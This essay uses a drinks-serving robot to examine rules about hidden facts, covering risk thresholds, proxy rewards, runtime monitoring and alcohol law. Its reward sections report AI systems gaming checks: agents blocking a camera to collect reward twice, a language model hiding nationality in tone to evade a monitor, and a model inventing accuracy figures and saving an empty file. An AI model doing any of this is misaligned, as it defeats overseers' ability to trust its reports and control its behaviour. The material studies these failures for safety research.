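Huemer has a harsher objection to limiting risk person by person. In his example, a soldier can end a just war in one of two ways, both of which would save far more lives than they take. The soldier can shoot a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10 per cent for each person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, because nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10 per cent. The case is extreme, but it shows that a limit for each person can't be the whole rule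 and that the total number of victims has to matter too.

Thresholds also seem arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to choose 1 per cent over 2. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose the outcomes, from best to worst, are refusing a minor, serving an adult, refusing an adult and serving a minor. Refusing the customer then dominates serving them exactly when p, the probability that the customer is a minor, is at least one half.

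This argument requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not numbers for how good or bad they are, so it suits people who refuse to trade violations against sales at any rate. But a threshold of one half is very lax. Tarsney admits that a judge who sentences someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent is not being careful enough, and offers the result as a minimum to which defenders of absolute rules can add stricter requirements.

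Tarsney suggests judging each choice about the skiers separately, even if one bullet carries out two choices. Someone who can shoot the skiers one at a time may then also shoot both at once, while someone who can only shoot both or neither may not. Tarsney calls this very counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. If one person may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people, then it seems that a thousand people may each do so, although there is a 99.996 per cent chance that somebody innocent will die. It is then hard to explain why one person may not take all thousand risks, or take them all by pressing a single button. Anyone who accepts every step ends up allowing the certain killing of ten innocent people to save ten thousand, which an absolute rule was meant to forbid.

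Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the trouble is unavoidable for absolute rules that judge each act by its own risks alone. Such a rule cannot at once give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others and treat equivalent acts alike. The cap on risk is a rule of this type. A rule that compares an act with the available alternatives can avoid this problem, for example by forbidding any act that is more wrongful than it needs to be. That would work for the doctor, who has to give one of the three medicines. It doesn't help the bar if the only wrong is serving a minor, because the bar can always eliminate that risk by refusing everyone.

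Lee-Stronach (2017) proposes another defence in *Moral priorities under risk*, which is to ignore very small risks. Strict priority then applies only to the risks that remain, so the driver may go to the pharmacy and the bar may serve customers whose cards are almost certainly genuine. But the result can depend on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. The probability that the customer is a minor may be 1 per cent, while the probability that the customer is a minor born on 3 May 2009 is far smaller. If the robot ignored the risk for each possible birthday separately, it would ignore the whole risk.

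Martin Smith warns that problems with ignoring small risks could undermine the whole framework, and suggests ignoring outcomes because they are abnormal rather than because they are improbable. The robot then could not ignore the risk from a camera that misses one minor in ten, however few minors came to the bar, because such misses are normal. A flawlessly forged card might count as abnormal, though probably not in a student town.

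Huemer's solution gives up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W, and a large W allows only extreme circumstances to outweigh the prohibition. This is the finite penalty again, and Tarsney objects that it gives up most of what made the prohibition distinctive. Huemer sees no evidence for the absolute version over this moderate one. The designer of a drinks robot has to choose a number for W, which a philosopher can avoid doing when defending the moderate version.

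## Rewards tied to a stand-in for the hidden fact

A penalty of any size requires someone or something to decide when a violation has happened. If nobody at the bar can tell how old customers are, the designer has to use a *stand-in*, an observable sign of the hidden fact. In many venues, human staff check ages once at the door and then serve anyone with a wristband. This can go badly wrong with a learning agent, because the agent may be able to affect who gets a wristband.

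### The concert venue

Armstrong and O'Rourke work through a case in which one robot does both jobs. It stands at the entrance of a concert venue early in the evening and serves drinks later. Their model follows a single attendee through three stages:

1. At the entrance, the robot sees whether the attendee looks adult. Half the attendees are adults, and appearance is right two times in three. The robot can give a wristband, withhold it or ask for ID, which always reveals the true age and settles who gets a wristband. Asking costs the robot 1, because it bothers the attendee.
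2. Humans then check the ID of 1 per cent of attendees. If the robot got the wristband wrong, they correct it and penalise the robot by 1.
3. At the bar, the robot sees whether the attendee has a wristband, and either serves them or doesn't.

Suppose only the entrance counts towards the reward. An attendee who looks adult has a 1/3 chance of being a minor, so giving them a wristband carries an expected penalty of 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300. Withholding it carries twice that, and asking for ID carries a penalty of 1. For an attendee who looks young, the penalties for giving and withholding are reversed. The robot therefore goes by appearance and never asks for ID. It would do the same even if humans checked everybody, because a guess would then carry an average penalty of 1/3, still less than the penalty for asking.

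Now add a reward for the bar: +1 for serving someone with a wristband and −1 for serving someone without. At the bar, the robot does what the designer wanted and serves only people with wristbands. At the entrance, however, each wristband is now worth almost a whole sale. For an attendee who looks young, and is therefore a minor two times in three, the options are:

- *Give a wristband.* This leads to a sale unless humans find a minor, which has a chance of 2/300 and also brings a penalty. The total is 298/300 − 2/300, or about 0.99.
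- *Withhold it.* This earns nothing unless humans find an adult. The robot then pays the penalty and makes a sale, which cancel out, so the total is 0.
- *Ask for ID.* This costs 1 and leads to a sale one time in three, for a total of −2/3.

Giving a wristband is also best if the attendee looks adult, so everybody gets one. The table shows the average results for 600 attendees.

| What the robot does at the entrance | Adults served | Minors served | Robot's reward |
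|---|---|---|---|
| Asks everyone for ID | 300 | 0 | −300 |
| Goes by appearance | 201 | 99 | 298 |
| Gives everyone a wristband | 300 | 297 | 594 |

Among these policies, the more minors the robot serves, the more reward it gets.

A much larger penalty for wrong wristbands would help. Above 249, the robot would ask everyone who looks young for ID, and above 399 it would ask everybody. But these thresholds depend on how often humans check, and would rise to 2,499 and 3,999 if the venue cut the checks to 0.1 per cent. Armstrong and O'Rourke look instead for rewards that give the robot no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

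### Paying for what a check would have shown

One proposed repair replaces the event "the attendee has a wristband" with "the attendee would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID". The robot never has to follow this default policy of always asking. In the model, ID always shows the true age, so the new event occurs exactly when the attendee is an adult, which the robot cannot change.

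Nobody observes this event directly, so the reward has to be calculated. Serving an attendee earns the probability that they are an adult minus the probability that they are a minor, given everything the robot has seen. The reward is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for someone who looks adult, so the robot serves them, and −1/3 for someone who looks young, so it refuses. Handing out a wristband no longer leads to a sale, and the robot goes back to judging by appearance.

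The method needs a default policy that gives the right answer and an accurate model of what that policy would have shown. If some minors carry forged cards that pass inspection, a policy of always asking for ID would give them wristbands, and the reward would count serving them as correct. The reward also doesn't depend on what happens to the real wristbands. If a steward took one off a drunk adult, the robot would still be rewarded for serving that person. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method does not suit cases where people want to control the robot through the event itself.

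### Paying only for the cases that humans checked

The other repair keeps the real wristbands but counts drinks only when a human has checked the attendee's ID. The robot gets +1 for serving a checked adult and −1 for serving a checked minor. Serving any of the other 99 per cent of attendees earns 0, whatever their age.

If the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks young, there is a 2/300 chance that humans find a minor, which gives a reward of −1, and a 1/300 chance that they check an adult, which gives a reward of 1 at the bar. The expected reward is −1/300, compared with 0 for withholding the wristband. Giving a wristband to someone who looks adult has an expected reward of 1/300, so the robot again gives wristbands only to people who look adult.

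This works only if the robot cannot influence whom humans check and can never be certain that someone went unchecked. If it knew that an attendee had gone unchecked, it would have no reason to refuse them a drink. The robot also loses only 1/300 of a sale by giving a wristband to someone who looks young instead of withholding it, so a bonus of 0.01 per wristband for keeping the queue moving would bring the original problem back.

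Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a variant in which the whole reward, including the penalty for asking for ID, counts only when humans check. The robot then acts as if humans checked everyone. It still does not ask for ID, because it loses 1 by asking and only 1/3 on average from wrong guesses. It would start asking everyone if the penalty for asking fell below 1/3. If only the reward for drinks depended on checks, that penalty would have to fall below 1/300.

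With all these repairs, the robot still serves 99 of the 300 minors. The repairs remove its reason to give everyone a wristband, but it still acts on its belief about age, so a minor who looks adult gets a drink unless a human happens to check. When the reward depends on what a check would have shown, asking for ID also becomes worthwhile once it lowers the reward by less than 1/3. Making that reduction smaller would therefore improve compliance more than another change to how the reward treats wristbands.

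### Undetected violations, controllable signs and profitable ignorance

The venue's reward has several faults that are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

A reward tied to a stand-in may penalise only detected violations. The penalty for a wrong wristband is correct when it arrives, but it arrives in only 1 per cent of cases, so a penalty of 1 has an expected value of 0.01. If the designer knows the detection rate and the robot cannot affect it, multiplying the penalty by 100 makes up for the missing cases. If the robot can affect detection, for example by serving young customers where the camera cannot see them, a larger penalty also gives it a stronger incentive to hide violations.

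Another fault is that it rewards a sign the agent controls. Better detection would not help, because a camera that recognised every wristband perfectly would still record all 297 sales to minors as legal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general form of this fault, in which a reward function relies on an assumed relationship between what it measures and what matters, and the agent can gain by changing that relationship instead of doing its task. A robot that had to rely on an age-estimation camera could do this by choosing the lighting that makes customers look oldest.

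A reward can also give an agent a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a designer thinks it unfair to penalise the robot for what it cannot see, and so penalises it only for serving customers it knows to be minors. One customer in ten is a minor, and asking for a card does not reduce the robot's reward. A robot that asks everyone makes 90 sales per hundred customers, while one that asks nobody makes 100 and is never penalised. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early example in which a cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its vision so that it finds none.

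A simple test for this last fault is whether free information can lower the robot's best expected reward. It cannot if the penalty depends on the customer's true age, because the robot could always ignore the information. If it can, the reward gives the robot a reason to stay ignorant. The venue's combined reward fails this test. Even if the reward deducted nothing for asking for ID, the robot would not ask, because a check that revealed a minor would lose it a sale.

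### Rewards that the agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory that covers these faults. It considers agents that learn what their reward function is while already trying to maximise it, and calls the learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stronger condition than being unriggable, because the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's observations help to reveal. "Has a wristband" is riggable in the same sense, because the robot can change its probability, whereas no action of the robot changes whether somebody is an adult.

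In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. In a small simulated grid, a banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching some money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and every step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent has asked, each goal's reward is given half weight.

Suppose the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". It should fetch the stethoscope, for a total of 0.9. Instead it takes the money without asking anyone, because not hearing the answer lets it value the money at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). Under the correct reward, it gets −0.1.

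If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to the mother and asks her, even though it already knows her answer, and then fetches the money. It collects a reward of 9.5, although going straight to the money would have been worth 9.9 to a banker and would also have been better for a doctor. A bar robot with this flaw might send every customer to the most lenient doorman.

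Being unriggable is not always enough. Half the concert's attendees are adults, so a switch that gave wristbands to minors instead of adults would leave the chance of a wristband at one half. If the robot had to set the switch before seeing the attendee, the process would be unriggable, but a robot that got more reward from minors would still flip it. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example with chess. A coin decides which side the agent plays and is supposed to win with, but the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded if the other side wins. It does so because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

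Their remedy is a general version of basing the reward on what a default policy would have shown. Their example is a reward written in an envelope. An agent that has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. But if it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in it doesn't change the reward. In the grid, agents with this kind of reward go straight to the right object in both cases.

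The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance. According to Armstrong and colleagues, almost any process that lets people adjust the reward while the agent is running is riggable, and even "asking a parent" needs a definition. For the bar, someone would have to define checking a card precisely enough that a robot couldn't satisfy the definition by glancing at the back.

### Rewarding the hidden fact itself

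A designer could avoid stand-ins by defining the reward on the true age, as in R(minor, serve) = −10. The robot cannot rig this reward, but it may also be unable to learn from it. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy shows that such rewards are in general unlearnable, even if no mistake has lasting effects.

Her example has two possible worlds and two actions. One action is right in the first world and the other is right in the second, but the agent observes the same thing whatever it does. Suppose all customers with red tickets are minors and those with green tickets are adults, or the other way round. If nobody tells the robot which, it could serve drinks for ten years without finding out. No learning method can do well in both worlds, compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

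The robot can still act on prior assumptions. Kosoy points out that replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed, leaves every policy's expected total unchanged. The earlier calculations for a thousand customers did this, using assumed figures for the share of minors and the accuracy of the visual check. But the robot cannot correct those assumptions without feedback. If the check flagged only 60 per cent of minors instead of the assumed 90, the share of customers it flagged would fall from 27 to 24 per cent, but the robot could equally attribute the drop to fewer minors coming in.

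Learning becomes possible if the reward depends only on differences that some experiment could detect. Kosoy calls such rewards *instrumental* and proves that each has a matching experiment. The experiment is certain to end, and its average result equals the reward for the state in which it began. The experiment may use a lot of resources or destroy what it measures. In one of Kosoy's examples, a machine shapes scrap metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at the result ruins it.

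In the bar, the experiment could be to ask for a customer's card just after serving them. This would be too late to prevent that sale, but a robot that did it occasionally would learn how often it misjudges age. Kosoy's learning method also alternates ordinary work with experiments. The proof that its losses are limited assumes that experiments take a limited time on average, that the agent can observe the state even if it does not know what the state is worth, and that no mistake does permanent damage. The last assumption fails if the bar can lose its licence over one illegal sale. If no test could distinguish a forged card from a genuine one, the robot would again be unable to learn a reward that depended on the difference.

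In a *monitored Markov decision process*, the reward may be hidden from the agent. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this with a POMDP, in which the state is hidden. A component called the monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward at each step. The reward exists even when the agent cannot see it, just as a supervisor's standards still apply after the supervisor has gone home. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to see its rewards but loses reward for as long as monitoring is on, which resembles a penalty for asking for ID.

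If some rewards can never be seen, no method is guaranteed to find the best policy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the policy that does best in the worst case. Their algorithm tries to observe every reward that can be observed, then assumes that the rest are as low as possible. They prove a bound on how much experience it needs. With this algorithm, a bar robot that had never learned the age of any young-looking customer would treat every sale to them as a violation and refuse them all.

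Their model also requires a truthful monitor, which either shows the real reward or reports that it is unavailable. The human checks at the concert do not meet this requirement, because when nobody checks an attendee, the robot receives a penalty of 0, just as it would for a correct wristband. If it received "unknown" instead and averaged only the checked cases, it would estimate an average penalty of 1/3, rather than 1/300, for giving a wristband to someone who looks adult. Treating unchecked cases as compliant is therefore an avoidable design error, separate from the shortage of checks.

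### Trained models that exploit stand-ins

The concert robot's behaviour comes from a calculation, but trained systems do similar things. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with a box and then getting both boxes into the hole. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the original team's data that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of runs and did the job as intended in 7.7 per cent.

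In another of their experiments, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject them using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The designers wanted to forbid the use of nationality, but their monitor penalised only mentions of it. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions still depended on nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

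*MONA* introduces a training method, also called MONA, that removes the link between steps. Each action gets credit for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be, but not for what the agent earns later. At the concert, bar sales would no longer count towards decisions at the entrance. The robot would judge age by appearance, and 99 minors would still get drinks. In the camera task, the method reduced blocking to zero and raised intended behaviour to 99.9 per cent.

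That result relied on an overseer with exact knowledge of the task. When Heath used trained classifiers instead, in much shorter runs, the best agent never blocked the camera but did the job in only 11.9 per cent of runs. Farquhar and colleagues found that the loan model went back to encoding nationality if the overseer's approval depended on simulated results of the agent's action. The method also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the answers its tests expect.

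Researchers usually can't measure how far a stand-in departs from the true reward, because they can't compute the true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could. A small language model had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, and a program worked out exactly which of ten facts about the request mattered. One stand-in checked only whether the facts in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. Trained on this stand-in, the model listed nearly every fact, in one case giving eight when three were enough. Its score on the stand-in reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

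The model exploited imperfect stand-ins that over-rewarded something it could easily do. The harm from the one described here recurred in all ten repeat runs, though its size varied. Random errors weakened the training signal without causing this kind of damage, and some other stand-ins that ranked good and bad explanations in roughly the right order did no harm. The designer of a robot with an age camera therefore has to consider both the camera's overall error rate and whether the robot can cause the errors that lead to sales.

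*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern for open-ended questions, using a stronger AI judge in place of the truth. During training, the training judge's scores kept rising, while the stronger judge's scores peaked and then fell. On a set of difficult medical questions, the gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 per cent. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the marking criteria at each training step, so that the model has no fixed target to exploit.

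Models also exploit stand-ins after training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. Cheating rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One task was to train a predictive model and report its accuracy. The checking program tested only for three numbers and a model file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program, made up the numbers and saved an empty file.

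DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same base model but had far less reinforcement learning, cheated 0.6 per cent of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where a model can pass the tests only by violating the written specification, leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

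The most effective remedy in Thaman's tests was to close off the shortcuts, for example by removing access to files that contained the answers. This cut cheating by 87.7 per cent without making the models less successful at the tasks. The equivalent at the concert venue would be to have a person at the door hand out the wristbands instead of the robot. The robot could then no longer gain by giving them to minors, but it would still serve any minor whom that person had mistaken for an adult.

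## What compliance can be checked against

A person who checks the robot's work afterwards usually knows less than the robot did. Suppose the till logs every drink with its time and price, and an inspector reads the logs from two nights. Each shows one beer sold at eleven. The customer was twenty-five on the first night and seventeen on the second. Because the logs are identical, any test of them gives the same result for both nights. It either misses the violation on the second night or wrongly reports one on the first.

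The argument about two customers with the same history also applies to the inspector. But unlike the robot, which had to decide before it poured the beer, the inspector can wait for further evidence, such as a complaint from the customer's parents.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

*Runtime verification* is the branch of computer science that checks systems while they run. A program called a monitor reads events as they happen and gives a verdict after each one. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the verdicts by what the monitor can know. It considers every course of events, past and future, that fits its observations so far. There are three verdicts:

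- *Satisfied*: the rule holds in all of them.
- *Violated*: the rule fails in all of them.
- *Undecided*: the rule holds in some and fails in others.

Suppose a monitor can see every drink the robot serves and every customer's age. For the rule "never serve alcohol to minors", its verdict is "undecided" at opening time, because the robot could still break the rule later. If the robot serves alcohol to a minor, the verdict changes permanently to "violated". Otherwise, it changes to "satisfied" once no violation is possible, either at closing time or when the last keg is empty.

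A monitor that observes the drinks served but not the customers' ages can never return the verdict "violated". Once the robot has served someone who might be a minor, the verdict stays "undecided", even after the bar has closed.

*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes the usual way to build such a monitor from a formula in temporal logic. Two automata run side by side, one for the formula and one for its negation. The verdict is "undecided" as long as the formula could still turn out either true or false.

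*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a set of verdicts that replaces "undecided" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". For a prohibition, "presumably true" means only that the monitor has detected no violation yet. A monitor without access to ages would give this verdict all night, however many minors the robot served.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) provides a more useful set of six verdicts, which account for facts the monitor cannot observe. Before the first sale, the monitor that lacks age data would report that the rule's status is unknown but that it will never detect a violation. After the first sale, it would report that the status will stay undefined whatever happens next. The owner could learn from either verdict, but not from a plain "undecided", that this monitor is useless for this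 rule.

### Whether a violation must eventually show

A hidden fault is *diagnosable* if an observer always detects it within a fixed number of steps. Bollig credits the idea to a 1995 paper by Sampath and colleagues and illustrates it with four small systems. In the bar, these correspond to four ways an illegal sale might affect the log.

| Effect of an illegal sale on the log | When the inspector finds out |
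|---|---|
| A warning appears two steps later and stays on | Within two steps |
| None | Never |
| The entry for that moment is blank | At once |
| A warning appears eventually, after a delay of any length | Eventually, but with no deadline |

The designer can test for this before the bar opens. Bollig proves that a system fails the test for a deadline of D steps exactly when it allows two courses of events, one with a fault and one without, that look the same until D steps after the fault. Given a finite model of the system, a computer can search for such a pair in polynomial time. If the designer wrongly assumes in the model that parents always complain, the bar may pass the test while violations go unnoticed.

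Diagnosability also makes it possible to confirm compliance. The monitor in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* could prove a violation but not compliance, because it might have missed a violation. If every violation triggers a warning within D steps, however, a log without warnings proves that no violations had occurred as of D steps ago. Bollig shows that a single observer can detect every violation by a deadline exactly when it can confirm compliance after the same delay.

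Several observers may detect every violation between them even though none of them can confirm compliance alone. Suppose every illegal sale leads to a complaint, either to the police or to the local council. One of the two then always learns of a violation. But on a night without complaints, neither can conclude that there was no violation, because the other may have received a complaint. They would have to pool their records to confirm compliance.

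Making violations visible can conflict with privacy. Bollig also discusses *opacity*, which means that an observer can never know whether a secret event has happened. If a bar stores nothing about its customers' ages, nobody can learn from its log whether a customer was underage, which protects the customers' privacy but also hides every sale to an underage customer.

### What proofs about learned detectors assume

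These results take the monitor's observations as given. In practice, a monitor may have to work from camera images, in which case any proof about it depends on a learned detector.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) considers a monitor that has no access to the true state, only to features that a neural network extracts from recent images. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the margin by which the system satisfies a rule. This bound is guaranteed to be correct with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The guarantee depends on calibration data, which are recorded episodes for which the researchers know the true states.

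For the bar's robot, someone would have to collect images of customers whose ages they had confirmed another way. The images would also have to resemble those the robot will see, so photographs from a border post would not be suitable. Even then, if the 95 per cent is an average over all customers, the errors could be concentrated among the seventeen-year-olds who look oldest.

Another approach is to write the rule in terms of the learned features, in which similar images lie close together. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does this, and warns that closeness need not match the distinctions a rule draws. Age limits are an extreme case. A customer looks the same on their eighteenth birthday as on the day before, but the rule treats the two days differently.

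Proofs of this kind also tend to assume that nobody is trying to fool the detector. In a *runtime assurance* system, a learned controller acts until a monitor detects danger, and then a simpler, safer controller takes over. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies mobile-phone networks, reports that every guarantee it identifies for such systems assumes that the monitor's error is either zero or random. It then constructs an attack in which two courses of events produce identical measurements. An error rate can't describe this failure, because it doesn't happen by chance. Similarly, a card reader might accept only one in 1,000 forgeries in a test set, but a minor who owns a forgery it accepts will get a drink every time.

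### A rule about facts and a rule about evidence

Inspectors often cannot check whether a bar served a minor, so many bars also follow a rule that is easier to check. A common one is the challenge age of 25 described earlier, which a Kent Police poster for shops calls Challenge 25. Unlike the rule that no minor is served, which is about facts, Challenge 25 is about evidence, because it depends on what the seller could see and did about it.

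Inspectors can check the robot's compliance with the rule about evidence using a log of each customer's picture, the request for a card and the scan of the card. Whether a customer "looks under 25" is a matter of opinion for human staff, but a robot's designer can define it as an estimate below 25 from a particular program, so two inspectors with the same log will always agree.

A robot can follow the rule about evidence and still break the rule about facts. In the earlier example with a thousand customers, a robot that asks for a card from everyone the camera flags and serves the rest follows its instructions perfectly, but still serves 10 minors. It can also break the rule about evidence without serving a minor, for example if it fails to ask a flagged customer who turns out to be 24.

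An inspector can't tell from the log alone how often following one rule means breaking the other. That requires testing the camera and the card reader on people of known age. The results may show that the challenge age should be higher, which would mean checking more adults. The robot must also be unable to edit the log, because otherwise the inspector can check only what the robot chose to record.

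### How liquor law combines the two

Section 146 of the *Licensing Act 2003*, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to sell alcohol to anyone under 18. That is a rule about facts. It then gives the seller a defence based on evidence, which has two parts:

1. The seller believed that the customer was 18 or over.
2. Either the seller had taken all reasonable steps to establish the customer's age, or nobody could reasonably have suspected from the customer's appearance that they were under 18.

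A seller who asks for evidence of age has taken all reasonable steps if the evidence would have convinced a reasonable person. A bartender who accepts an excellent forgery has therefore sold alcohol to a minor but has a defence. Somebody charged because of another person's act, such as an employer, has a defence if they exercised "all due diligence". Because the section refers to another person, it is unclear how this defence would apply to a robot's owner.

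In many American states, selling alcohol to a minor is a *strict liability* offence. According to the legal website FindLaw, this means the prosecution doesn't have to prove the seller knew the customer was under age. In 1902, the Oregon Supreme Court held that a seller's belief about a customer's age was no defence, "however honestly entertained".

Most states now soften this. *Data on a Specific Date*, a table of state laws as of January 2019, lists some defence for sellers in 45 of 51 jurisdictions (the fifty states and the District of Columbia). In 40 of these, including Oregon, the listed defence depends on identification, and in the other five it is broader. In Hawaii, for example, a seller who acted in good faith has a defence if the customer's appearance and the circumstances led them to an honest but mistaken belief. The table lists no defence for the remaining six jurisdictions,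 but sellers there may still have one.

Alcohol sellers in Ireland could once defend themselves by showing any "reasonable grounds" for believing that a customer was over 18, but parliament narrowed this defence in 2000. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court finds limited defence for selling alcohol to underage persons constitutional* reports that the narrower version survived a challenge.

Some laws now cover machines explicitly. California's *Business and Professions Code section 25660* (Public.Law, version updated January 2026) gives a defence to a seller who has demanded, seen and relied on official identification, or who has used a biometric system. The system must link a person's face or fingerprint to identification it has reviewed and authenticated. This would suit a robot that checks a card once and then recognises the customer for the rest of the night, but not one that only estimates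 ages.

The British government takes a similar position on age estimation. *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026), from the government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, explains a draft order that would let bars in England and Wales accept digital proofs of age. A registered and independently audited service has to confirm the proof, because looking at a phone screen is not enough to tell a genuine proof from a copy. The bar usually needs to learn only that the customer is old enough and rightfully holds the proof. An inspector could therefore use a log of these confirmations to check compliance with the rule about evidence, and the log would not need to include anyone's date of birth.

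According to OfDIA, sellers may not use age estimation for alcohol sales, even as a test. Self-service checkouts also need some supervision, because the seller has to refuse drunk customers and prevent adults from buying for minors. A robot in London therefore couldn't rely on the visual check from the running example, and it probably couldn't work alone.

A designer can copy either legal approach into a reward function, but they give the robot different incentives. Under strict liability, the penalty depends on the customer's true age, so a free device for detecting forged cards can only increase the robot's expected reward. If the robot instead escapes the penalty whenever it has seen a convincing card, the detector can only reduce its sales, and the robot does best to leave it switched off. This is the profitable ignorance described earlier, but it now arises only after the robot has asked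 for a card. The designer can prevent it by making the rule about evidence require the robot to use the detector.

### Test purchases

An inspector can make up for the missing ages by sending in a buyer whose age is known. The *Oklahoma Underage Access to Alcohol Report* (2025), from the state's mental health department (ODMHSAS), describes a large test of this kind. Between February and June 2025, twenty buyers aged 16 to 20, all under Oklahoma's legal age of 21, tried to buy beer at 642 randomly selected shops, restaurants and bars. The buyers carried their own identification and showed it if asked.

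The sellers let them buy the beer in 16.2 per cent of attempts, down from 26.3 per cent in 2023. In bars and clubs, the figure was 31.9 per cent. Whether they got the beer depended heavily on what the seller did first.

| What the seller did | Attempts that ended in a sale |
|---|---|
| Asked the buyer's age and checked ID | 2.6% |
| Asked the buyer's age only | 0% |
| Checked ID only | 10.8% |
| Neither | 81.7% |

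Sellers checked identification in about 88 per cent of attempts. Together with the last row of the table, this implies that at least about 40 of the 104 illegal sales took place after the seller had looked at a genuine card showing that the buyer was too young. These sellers broke the rule about facts even though they followed the rule about evidence, at least by asking for a card.

The ABC Appeals Board's *California Minor Decoy Law* (2026), training material for the board that hears appeals in licensing cases, describes two clerks who sold beer to 18-year-olds after checking their ages. One looked at the buyer's driving licence and remarked "I would never have guessed it". The other asked the buyer for his date of birth and heard the correct answer.

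A card reader that subtracts dates correctly would not make these mistakes, so a robot that scanned everybody's card should pass nearly every test of this kind. But the tests leave out the customers most likely to fool it. Oklahoma hired only buyers who looked 18 to 20, based on the average of strangers' guesses. California requires its test buyers to look under 21, answer questions about their age truthfully, and carry either their own identification or none. These conditions are fair to human sellers, but a perfect score under them provides no evidence about minors who look 26 or carry a forged card. To test robots, an inspector would also need buyers with forged and borrowed cards.

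British test purchases often measure whether staff ask for identification, rather than whether they sell to minors. According to Morning Advertiser's *On-trade serving 1 in 4 teens alcohol without asking for ID* (2017), the auditing company Serve Legal uses young-looking testers aged 18 and 19, who may legally buy alcohol. In more than 6,800 tests in 2016, mostly of pubs, bars and restaurants, staff asked for identification in 72 per cent of visits. In the other 28 per cent, they broke Challenge 25 but did not serve a minor. The trade magazine Convenience Store (2025) gives a pass rate of 79 per cent for Serve Legal's alcohol audits so far that year. In an article on the period after the pandemic, Convenience Store put the rate at 60 per cent for pubs and bars, and 33 per cent for those run by tenants.

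Identification checks can be skipped entirely when software takes an order for alcohol and someone else hands over the drink. *Alcohol Access State Identification Check Failure Rates in the Age of E-Commerce* (2025) found that checks failed in about 65 per cent of American online orders for takeaway alcohol. The failure rate was 26.7 per cent when drivers from outside companies delivered the orders and 90 per cent when customers collected them in person.

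### What a clean audit establishes

In January 2025, all 70 inspections of alcohol sellers in St. Mary's County, Maryland, found that staff checked identification properly. *St. Mary's Alcohol Licensees Receive 100% Pass Rate for Checking IDs* (St. Mary's County Health Department, 2025) describes this as an improvement on 96 per cent the year before. These results don't show that sellers in the county always check identification.

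Let q be the true failure rate. If the checks are random and independent, the chance that n of them find no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of q for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The limit is 4.2 per cent for 70 clean checks and 2.95 per cent for 100. An inspector who randomly checks 100 of the robot's 10,000 servings and finds no minors can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that at most about 300 of the 10,000 were illegal.

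Southern Maryland News Net's *St. Mary's Alcohol Licensees Continue Strong ID-Checking Performance* (2025) reports that the county's next round of inspections found one failure in 96, and describes the result as slightly down. The two rounds are consistent with the same failure rate. If the rate had been 1 per cent all along, a round of 70 checks would have found no failures about half the time.

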